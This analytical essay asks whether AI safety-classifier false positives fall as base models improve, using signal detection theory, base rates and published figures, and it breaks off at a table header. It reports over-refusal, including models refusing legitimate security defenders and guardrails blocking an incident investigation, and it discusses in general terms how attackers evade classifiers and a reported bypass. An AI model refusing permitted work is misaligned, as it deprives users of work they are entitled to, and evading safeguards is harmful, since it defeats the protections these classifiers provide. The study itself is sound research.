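# Do false positives from AI safety classifiers fall as models improve?

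## Safety classifiers, false positives and the expectation in question

A safety classifier is an automated filter that checks what people ask an AI model and what the model answers, and blocks or redirects whatever looks dangerous. Companies that sell access to powerful language models use these filters against a few kinds of serious misuse, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The filters also catch some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. A biology student or a programmer hunting a bug may get a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model. Whether false positives fall as AI improves depends a good deal on what one counts and on how cautiously the developer sets the filter. One might expect them to fall because developers build classifiers out of language models, and a better language model should be better at telling harmless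 requests from dangerous ones.

### Where a classifier sits and what follows a flag

Much of the public detail about safety classifiers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that run alongside the main one (the guarded model) and stop it from responding when they detect a potentially harmful request or answer.

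Developers can put a classifier at several points. An input classifier reads the request before the guarded model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Either can go wrong for lack of context, since an answer may look innocent without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They also used a probe, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each word. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation. They estimated that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

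A flagged request is not always refused. When a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the system usually falls back to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Some flags only trigger a closer check. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe monitors all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, so the system can tolerate more false positives from the probe. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for later review, partly to find new attacks and partly to find false positives.

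Developers also train the guarded model itself to decline dangerous requests, and it sometimes declines harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Over-refusal and a classifier's mistaken block need different remedies, because retraining the guarded model can leave the classifier unchanged. From outside, the two look much alike. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says that both return the status "refusal", and that an extra label identifies the classifier responsible, though the label can be missing. Complaints about AI safeguards often fail to distinguish the two. Scale Labs, for instance, criticises models for refusing legitimate security defenders, which is over-refusal and would not be fixed by a better classifier.

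### Counting the errors

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All requests | about 595 | about 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's catch rate, or recall, is 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of harmful requests. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is 0.05%. Its flag rate, the share of all traffic that it flags, is about 0.06%. Because misuse is rare, about 84% of the flags are false, even though the classifier flags only one harmless request in 2,000. If the false-positive rate were halved, about 72% of the flags would still be false.

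Published figures mix these measures. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference matters little when misuse is as rare as in the example. It matters much more whether the developer counts requests or whole sessions. Anthropic counted sessions when it reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of them. A session can contain dozens of requests, and it is counted if even one of them is flagged.

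Whether a flag counts as a false positive also depends on the policy it is judged against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of what the classifier should block. In June 2026, the Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. Under a policy against bioweapons, that is a clear mistake. But Bricken and colleagues describe the launch policy as fallback on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, and under that policy the flag was correct. Anthropic later called such blocks false positives, so it was judging them against a narrower policy than the one it had launched with. A developer can therefore remove many false positives by rewriting the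 policy, without making the classifier any better at applying it.

The developer also sets the threshold, which is the score above which a classifier flags a request or answer. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When a team fixes the refusal rate in advance like this, a better classifier catches more harmful content, while the false positive rate stays roughly the same.

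### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate. In its account of 30 June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could help defenders or attackers. They also block a band of requests, called the safety margin, that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm. Anthropic says it sets the classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through.

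The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifier misses. It also means that an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only requests that pose little danger. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

False positives can rise even when the underlying model stays the same. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This increase came within three weeks of the launch, without any change to Fable 5 itself.

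Accuracy still matters. A developer wants a margin because its classifier cannot confidently separate nearly harmless content from slightly harmful content. A more accurate classifier needs less margin for the same assurance. Developers build classifiers from base models, so better base models could narrow the margin. That will happen only if the developer uses the extra accuracy to block fewer harmless users, and if a missed attack has not become more damaging in the meantime.

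### What the overhead consists of

The most obvious problem with a false positive is that a harmless request gets no useful answer. Google warns developers that a block can leave an application with nothing to show the user, and notes that most popular chatbots show a canned apology instead.

Fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, but the user gets a weaker answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5 a composite pass rate of 22.0% on one independent test, but 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap is at best a rough guide to the effect of fallback. Bricken and colleagues explain that a false positive can also affect the rest of a conversation, because once one turn has fallen back, the system may send later turns straight to the weaker model.

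False positives also interrupt work, especially for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff at the company, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by submitting large volumes of real attack commands to commercial models for analysis. The providers' "guardrails" (a word that covers both classifiers and trained refusals) blocked the requests, so the team moved the work to GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own machines. *The safety penalty*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, treats this as a serious delay. Hugging Face's account is milder, reporting that AI analysis still let it do in hours what would usually take days. However, Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise Hugging Face had to switch models during an emergency.

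Classifiers also add computing costs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers estimated that using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of classifiers at close to 5% of total running costs for some models. Anthropic's newest published design adds roughly 1%. The developer also bears part of the cost of a block. When a classifier stops a Fable 5 request before any output, Anthropic does not charge for the input, and it discounts the input to the fallback model.

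Delay gets less attention, but Pan (2026) argues in *The Guardrail Tax*, a practitioner's blog post, that it matters more than financial cost. According to Pan, a tiered set of checks can keep the usual delay under 30 milliseconds, while asking a large model to judge each response can add hundreds. These are one engineer's figures, but the point about design seems sound. Nearly every user waits for a check, including those whose requests pass.

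### Three versions of the expectation

"False positives will fall as models improve" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

- **Accuracy:** the false-positive rate falls when policy scope and catch rate stay fixed. This is a claim about how well classifiers tell harmless from harmful.
- **Traffic:** the share of harmless traffic affected falls. This is what users notice, and it depends on the policy, the margin and the mix of requests as well as on accuracy.
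- **Total cost:** everything in the overhead, taken together, falls relative to the value of the guarded model.

A classifier can become more accurate and still block more harmless users. For example, a developer might halve its classifier's errors under a fixed policy, then extend the policy from weapons to most of biology. The number of harmless users blocked can also fall without any gain in accuracy, for instance when an access programme gives verified researchers looser safeguards and the classifier no longer screens their requests.

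The total burden on users can diverge from both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), defends Fable 5's strict filters on this ground. He argues that if Anthropic had not released the model with these filters, users would have had Opus for all of their queries instead of about 5%. A better model can leave its users better off even if it blocks them more often. Talos reaches the opposite conclusion from a comparison with openly available models that have far fewer restrictions. It argues that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly put up with the blocks without getting a better model in exchange.

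*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum post of June 2026, makes a more general argument about total cost. If a developer applies an expensive safety measure only where catastrophe is possible, the average cost stays small. Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive, for example, adds roughly 10% overall. This arithmetic holds for computing costs, but a low average does not help a harmless user whose request falls within the 0.1%.

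### Promises, forecasts and doubts

Anthropic has promised several times to reduce false positives. When it launched Fable 5, it said it would "reduce false positives as quickly as we can", and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes a company representative, Penn, making a similar promise. These promises concern tuning one product, and Anthropic could keep them all without showing that better base models reduce false positives. In August 2026 it reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It credited a rewritten set of rules, new training data and a retrained classifier, and did not mention a stronger base model. Because the rules changed, the result supports the traffic version of the expectation but does not test the accuracy version.

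Outside the company, the software engineer Addy Osmani comes closest to a forecast. He expected many of Fable 5's downgrades to "reverse quickly" because he thought the filter had been tightened in haste and normal tuning would loosen it. Mowshowitz wants the 5% cut to 1% and then to 0.1%, but this is more a demand than a prediction, and he calls the problem hard. None of these statements is based on improvement in the base model.

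Among the doubters, Talos argues that guardrails become more restrictive as models advance in cybersecurity, though Fable is the only tightly guarded new model it names. Mowshowitz thinks that reliably stopping cyber misuse will necessarily send a lot of legitimate use to the weaker model, because so many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic itself warned, in a June statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that making certain hidden safeguards visible would cause more false positives for a time, since users can more easily probe what they can see. Even when announcing the 85% cut, it wrote that some false positives will "inevitably" remain.

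People who expect better base models to reduce false positives therefore mostly infer this from how developers build classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, so improvements in the base model can carry over to the classifier. The same kind of progress also gives the guarded model more dangerous abilities, which Anthropic cited as its reason for blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5.

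## What theory predicts: accuracy, thresholds and the cost of a miss

Better base models make classifiers more accurate, but they also make the models those classifiers guard more dangerous. Signal detection theory puts both effects into one calculation. Engineers had worked it out by 1954 for radar, where operators had to tell aircraft from noise, and researchers later applied it to perception, medical diagnosis and airport security. The hypothetical figures below show how much more accurate a classifier must be to offset a given rise in danger.

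### Two bell curves and a threshold

A classifier scores every request, giving higher scores to those that look more dangerous. Some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look ordinary, so scores vary within each group. Locke and Robinson (2021) set out the standard model in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, a paper on mood disorders. In this model, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same spread, but the harmful curve lies further to the right. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), is called d', pronounced "d-prime". A larger d' means that the curves overlap less, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

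Put the harmless average at 0 and the harmful average at d', and let t be the threshold. Then:

false-positive rate = Φ(−t)

catch rate = Φ(d' − t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose d' is 5 and the developer insists on catching 99% of harmful requests. In a bell curve, 99% of cases lie above a point 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold goes at 5 − 2.33 = 2.67. About 0.375% of harmless requests score higher than that. Now suppose a better base model raises d' to 5.6. The threshold can move up to 3.27 without lowering the catch rate, and the false-positive rate drops to 0.053%. The 12% increase in d' removes about 86% of the false positives because the tail of a bell curve thins quickly. These values roughly reproduce the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% between two generations of Anthropic's classifiers.

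This result depends on the developer keeping the required catch rate fixed. If the developer raises it from 99% to 99.9% at the same time, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations below the harmful average, at 2.51. The false-positive rate is then about 0.60%, higher than at the start, even though the classifier has become much more accurate.

Doctors face the same choice about how to use a gain in accuracy. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe an experiment in which a checklist and a statistical aid helped general radiologists to tell malignant from benign breast abnormalities. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the aid raised the catch rate from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept the catch rate at 67% and cut the false-positive rate to 8%. In a hospital with 1,000 such cases, 32% of them malignant, that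 is a choice between finding 42 more cancers and making 82 fewer false-positive decisions. A developer whose classifier improves from d' = 5 to d' = 5.6 has similar options:

| What the developer does with the gain | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, d' = 5 | 0.375% | 1% |
| Keeps the catch rate at 99% | 0.053% | 1% |
| Keeps the false-positive rate as it was | 0.375% | 0.17% |
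| Raises the catch rate to 99.9% | 0.60% | 0.1% |

A false-positive rate by itself therefore gives little information about accuracy. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical breast-cancer screeners. One has a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and the other has 95% and 50%. Under the bell-curve model their d' values are 1.68 and 1.64, so they are almost equally accurate but have set different thresholds. An outsider also needs the catch rate, preferably at several thresholds, to tell a more accurate classifier from a less cautious one. Plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives an ROC curve, and only a gain in accuracy raises the whole curve.

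### The price of a miss

So far the catch rate has been an arbitrary requirement. A developer can instead derive it from what the two kinds of error cost.

Imagine lowering the threshold by a tiny amount. The classifier now flags a few more requests, all with scores right at the old threshold. Some of them are harmful, and stopping them saves the cost of a miss. The others are harmless, and each adds the cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the savings exceed the added cost, so the best threshold is the score at which the two are equal. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, this happens where the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless curve equals

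β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions, and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). When the two bell curves have equal spread, the ratio of their heights at a score t is exp(d't − d'²/2). Setting that equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

t = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

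The term d'/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term, which Locke and Robinson also derive, moves the threshold from that midpoint depending on how rare harm is and how bad each kind of error is.

Any threshold thus implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not the developer has worked it out. At d' = 5, a threshold of 2.67 corresponds to a β of about 2.4. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that threshold is optimal only if a miss is about 4,200 times as bad as a false alarm. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a study of aviation security, criticises officials for leaving such trade-offs implicit, because the assumed values "may neither optimize safety nor be acceptable to all stakeholders". The same criticism would apply to a developer that published its false-positive rate but never said how much harm it thought it was preventing.

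If the guarded model becomes more dangerous, so that a miss does ten times as much harm, β falls to a tenth of its value and the best threshold falls by ln(10)/d'. At d' = 5, the threshold falls by 0.46, from 2.67 to 2.21. The catch rate rises from 99% to 99.7%, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.375% to about 1.3%, so the same classifier blocks harmless users about three and a half times as often.

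Improving the classifier has the opposite effect. If d' rises from 5 to 5.6 and costs stay the same, the best threshold rises and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.16%. The rate would fall to 0.053% if the whole gain went to reducing false positives, but a developer that minimises total cost uses part of the gain to miss fewer attacks. If the cost of a miss also rises tenfold, the false-positive rate is about 0.55%, which leaves harmless users worse off than before the improvement.

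The formula also gives the accuracy, d', needed to hold the false-positive rate at 0.375% as misses are weighted more heavily. The table lists these values, assuming the developer always chooses the best threshold.

| Cost of a miss, compared with the start | d' needed | Resulting catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 5.00 | 99% |
| 10 times | 5.84 | 99.92% |
| 100 times | 6.50 | 99.993% |
| 1,000 times | 7.06 | 99.9994% |

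False positives fall only if accuracy improves faster than this schedule. The first tenfold rise in the cost of a miss requires a gain in d' of 0.84 standard deviations, and the next requires 0.66. The gain from 5 to 5.6, which looked large when the catch rate was fixed, offsets a rise in cost of a little under fivefold. In percentage terms, d' can grow far more slowly than the cost of a miss, because it only has to keep up with the logarithm of that cost. Testing whether it does requires estimates of both quantities for successive models.

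There is some evidence that developers behave roughly as the formula suggests. Anthropic widened its safety margin for Fable 5, a model with more dangerous abilities than its predecessors. In a later account of the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it blocks "a large fraction" of what it calls low-risk dual use, which includes finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic also expects the underlying model's cyber abilities to make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". If more attackers come, p rises. While harm remains rare, a tenfold rise in p lowers the best threshold by as much as a tenfold rise in the cost of a miss.

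If a stronger model is also more useful, a wrongly blocked user loses more, which gives the developer a reason to raise the threshold. This could offset the growing danger, because the best threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false positive. If both rise tenfold, the best threshold does not change. The pessimistic result holds only if danger grows faster than usefulness, which may be true of hacking or virology but not of most other work.

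The cost of a miss also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic makes this point in a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour gets the lowest rating. By this reasoning, the cost of a miss for a given model should fall as rival models and ordinary tools catch up, and its developer could then loosen the classifier. The cost would be high again for each new frontier model. Users might therefore see false positives fall over the life of every model and still find the newest one as heavily filtered as the last one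 was at launch.

Making false positives less harmful can make them more common. Swets and colleagues mention that a less invasive needle biopsy reduced the harm of a false alarm in breast screening, and that doctors may have begun to flag more cases as a result. Fallback to a weaker model could have the same effect. If it halves the harm of a false positive, the best threshold at d' = 5 drops by 0.14 and the false-positive rate rises from 0.375% to 0.56%. The total harm from false positives still falls by about a quarter, but more harmless users are flagged.

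The analysis so far treats the cost of a miss as one number, but most misses probably lead to nothing and a very few could be disastrous. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) criticises traditional signal detection work for ignoring such variation in outcomes. A developer that cares about the average outcome can put the average cost into the formula. One that mainly fears the worst case will set a lower threshold than the average justifies, and greater accuracy will not necessarily change that choice.

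### When harm is rare

The formula for β contains the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, which is enormous for a popular chatbot. Computer security researchers faced the same imbalance in the 1990s, when they built systems to detect intruders from logs of ordinary computer activity. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, contrary to the prevailing view, the false-alarm rate limits how well such systems work. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare the event is.

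The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would affect 0.002% of the records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, this falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson thought that nobody would then care when an alarm went off. In the test results he reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he thought acceptable, though the best came close to his target.

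If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a safety classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, the rise in d' from 5 to 5.6 lowers the share of flags that are false only from about 97% to 84%. This is similar to the result in the earlier example of a million requests.

Axelsson's strict target does not carry over directly to safety classifiers, because it came from the limits of a human security officer, who stops paying attention when half of the alarms are false. A classifier that blocks requests automatically has no such limit, but its false alarms block harmless users' requests. The human limit applies again when a developer wants staff to review flagged traffic or to ban accounts based on a flag.

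Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions would not grow at the same rate. Growth in harmless AI use could likewise make misuse a smaller share of all use. If that share fell to a tenth of its earlier level, the cost formula would raise the best threshold at d' = 5 to 3.13. The false-positive rate would drop to about 0.09% and the catch rate to 97%. A developer that has promised a fixed catch rate cannot raise its threshold this way, so its false-positive rate stays the same and a growing share of its flags are false.

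One response to rare harm is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and that ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and it analyses policies based on waiting times as an alternative. Signal detection theory supports the general idea, because d' grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally accurate checks. Two such checks with a d' of 5 each have a combined d' of about 7.1. The gain will be smaller in practice, since classifiers built from similar base models tend to make the same mistakes. Waiting is also riskier for AI safety classifiers than it was for the log-reading systems of the 1990s, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs.

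### Longer tasks, more interruptions

A false-positive rate per exchange (one request and its answer) becomes less informative as people give AI agents longer jobs, which involve many exchanges without supervision. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, each independently. The chance of at least one flag in a session of n harmless exchanges is then 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, or about 4.9% for 100 exchanges.

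| Exchanges in the session | Sessions interrupted at 0.05% per exchange | Sessions interrupted at 0.005% per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.9% |

If sessions become ten times as long, the false positive rate per exchange must fall to about a tenth to keep the share of interrupted sessions the same. If the catch rate stays constant, d' must rise by 0.60 to achieve this, which equals the whole improvement from 5 to 5.6.

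The tasks that AI models can complete are getting longer quickly, at least on benchmarks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If the number of exchanges in a session grew as fast, d' would have to rise by about 0.6 every year before users noticed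 any improvement.

That condition may not hold. METR measures tasks in hours of human work, which don't correspond to a fixed number of exchanges. A stronger model may do more in each exchange, so sessions could grow more slowly than the horizon. People also don't necessarily give models the longest tasks the models can manage. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Sessions are probably getting longer, but tenfold growth a year looks more like an upper estimate than a forecast.

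The assumption that flags are independent is also wrong in a predictable way, because flags cluster. For a given average rate, clustering lowers the share of sessions that are interrupted but concentrates the interruptions on a few specialist users. A session about holiday plans may run for 1,000 exchanges without a flag, while a session about malware analysis stays close to the threshold throughout. Suppose that 2% of sessions concern sensitive subjects, and that the classifier flags 2.5% of the exchanges in those sessions and none elsewhere. The average is still 0.05% of exchanges. Among sessions of 100 exchanges, only 1.8% now contain a flag, compared with 4.9% under independence, but 92% of the sessions on sensitive subjects contain at least one.

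If an average of 0.05% of exchanges are flagged, between 0.05% and 5% of 100-exchange sessions could contain a flag. The share is lowest if every exchange in the affected sessions is flagged, and highest if no session has more than one flag. Inferring the per-exchange rate from the per-session rate is just as uncertain. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions would fit independent flags on 0.05% of exchanges if sessions have 100 exchanges, or on 0.5% if they have ten.

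Length can also help the classifier. If an attack needs ten harmful exchanges, and stopping any one of them stops the attack, a classifier with an independent 37% chance of catching each exchange will stop 99% of such attacks. The developer could then raise the threshold and block far fewer harmless users. But this works only where harm builds up over several steps, and the catches may not be independent, because the exchanges in one attack are likely to share whatever feature caused the first miss. Axelsson raised a related problem in intrusion detection, where researchers had not settled how much data a system should examine before anyone can say that it has missed an attack. Developers of safety classifiers also have to decide whether to judge single exchanges or whole sessions, and their false-positive rates depend on that decision.

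### Real scores and real traffic

Rates like 0.05% depend on the far edge of the harmless curve, where the assumption of a bell shape matters most and is hardest to check. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) compared the model with results from psychology experiments and several diagnostic fields. Bell curves fitted the data well, but the slopes of the fitted lines varied from task to task, and a slope other than one means that the two curves have unequal spreads. If d' is 5 but the harmful scores spread 20% more widely than the harmless ones, a 99% catch rate brings a false-positive rate of 1.4% instead of 0.375%. Harmful requests could well vary more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look, because some people try to disguise them.

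Harmless traffic is also unlikely to form a single curve. Most of it has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but a small part comes from people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Suppose this second group makes up 1% of harmless requests and its average score is only two standard deviations below the harmful average. With d' at 5 for everything else and a catch rate of 99%, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.0%, and nearly two-thirds of the false positives come from that 1% of requests. If d' for the ordinary requests rises to 5.6 while the difficult group stays two standard deviations away, the overall rate falls to 0.68%. An improvement that removed 86% of false positives in the simple model removes about a third of them here, and further progress on ordinary requests cannot take the rate below about 0.63%.

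What happens after that depends on whether better base models can separate the difficult group too. They may do so where the classifier misunderstood a technical request, but where the text does not reveal what the person intends, the classifier needs information from outside the conversation.

Labeling errors in the test data are another limit. Swets and colleagues warn that wrongly classified cases distort any measurement of accuracy. The distortion matters little when false-positive rates are around 20%, but a great deal when they are below 0.1%. If one request in 1,000 in a supposedly harmless test set is really harmful, a perfect classifier will flag it and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At some point, a developer has to correct its test labels before it can show further progress.

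The theoretical model also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, but a more capable guarded model will attract new kinds of requests. If it can analyse malware or plan laboratory work, for example, people will ask it about both more often, and such requests score closer to the threshold than requests for recipes. In the example with two groups, doubling the difficult share from 1% to 2% raises the false-positive rate at d' = 5 from about 1.0% to 1.6%, even though the classifier treats each request as it did before.

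Tests can conceal this kind of change. Axelsson discusses an evaluation by Lincoln Labs for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which testers inserted attacks into simulated network traffic. On attacks that were new to the detectors, detection rates fell sharply, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, which favours a detector whose model of normal activity is too narrow. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. A safety classifier that does well on last year's harmless conversations could have the same weakness, and raise more false alarms when users start giving agents unfamiliar work.

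### Opponents who adapt

Unlike the targets of radar or breast screening, attackers study the detector. Axelsson pointed out that makers of detection systems cannot keep the detection rules secret once the systems are on sale, and that skilled intruders will vary their techniques to evade those rules. A user of a public AI model can similarly learn about its classifier by watching which requests it blocks.

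In the bell-curve model, adaptation by attackers moves the harmful curve to the left. Suppose attackers lower their scores by one standard deviation on average, which reduces d' from 5 to 4. If the developer leaves the threshold alone, the catch rate falls from 99% to 91%. If the developer lowers the threshold to restore the 99% catch rate, the false-positive rate rises from 0.375% to 4.7%. The classifier then blocks more than twelve times as many harmless requests, even though harmless users have not changed what they ask.

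A given catch rate also offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If a classifier catches 99% of attempts, a person who tries 100 independent variations of a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account long before the hundredth. Still, because people can try repeatedly, developers have reason to demand catch rates well above 99% for the most dangerous requests, and each further increase produces more false positives unless accuracy also improves.

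Attackers adapt, so a catch rate measured against known attacks is likely to overstate performance against future ones. One purpose of the safety margin is to leave room for attacks the developer has not yet seen. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it has little reason to remove the margin completely, even if its classifier performs almost perfectly in tests.

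It is hard to say in general whether better base models help attackers or developers more. They could help a classifier recognise a familiar request in an unfamiliar form, which would raise d' where attackers had lowered it, but attackers can also use better models to search for weaknesses. When a developer finds a new attack, it can train the classifier on examples instead of lowering the threshold for everyone. In principle, this restores the catch rate without blocking more harmless requests, but the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests than the one before it.

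## Experiments on how classifier accuracy changes with model size

Signal detection theory shows how a gain in accuracy affects false positives, but only experiments can show whether a better base model produces that gain. A direct test would build classifiers from models of several sizes and compare their false positives when each catches the same share of harmful requests. Hardly anyone has published such a test. Most studies report a single score that combines false positives with missed harmful requests, and the few that separate them usually let the catch rate vary between models. The available results suggest that larger models make better classifiers, but the gain is often small, and training data frequently matters more.

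### Three sizes of Gemini with the same instructions

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In one comparison, three Gemini 2.5 models (Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, from cheapest to most capable) classified requests using the same written instructions. The test included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

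The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are estimates of how the classifiers would compare at an equal catch rate, calculated by applying the bell-curve model to those figures.

| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged | Short attacks caught | Estimated d' | Hard negatives flagged at a 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 25.5% | 88.6% | 1.87 | 28% |
| Flash | 14.1% | 91.4% | 2.44 | 12% |
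| Pro | 6.7% | 84.0% | 2.49 | 11% |

Flash is clearly more accurate than Flash-Lite. Pro flags half as many harmless requests as Flash, but it also misses more attacks in all five attack sets that the team tried. At equal catch rates, Pro has almost no advantage over Flash, so it behaves like a classifier of about the same accuracy with a more lenient threshold.

Judging by the percentages, the test included only about 150 hard negatives, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Pro also ran with its hidden reasoning set to the minimum, and might have done better with more.

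### Guard models released in several sizes

Several companies release guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and answers. Some come in more than one size, measured in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Comparing these sizes could show whether larger models produce fewer false positives, but developers mostly publish an F1 score, which combines false positives and missed harmful content into one number.

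F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct). On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a classifier that catches 85% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones has an F1 of about 89.5. A classifier that catches 95% and flags 17.4% has about the same F1, although it blocks more than three times as many harmless requests. A higher F1 in a larger model could therefore mean fewer false positives, fewer misses or some of both.

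Outsiders often cannot tell which. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark paper that reports catch rates and false-positive rates alongside F1, notes that many commercial guardrails give a verdict without a score. Without scores, a tester cannot move the threshold to equalise the catch rates.

With that caveat, F1 usually rises with size. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and final answers that four open models produced in response. The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest model tested in each of five families.

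| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
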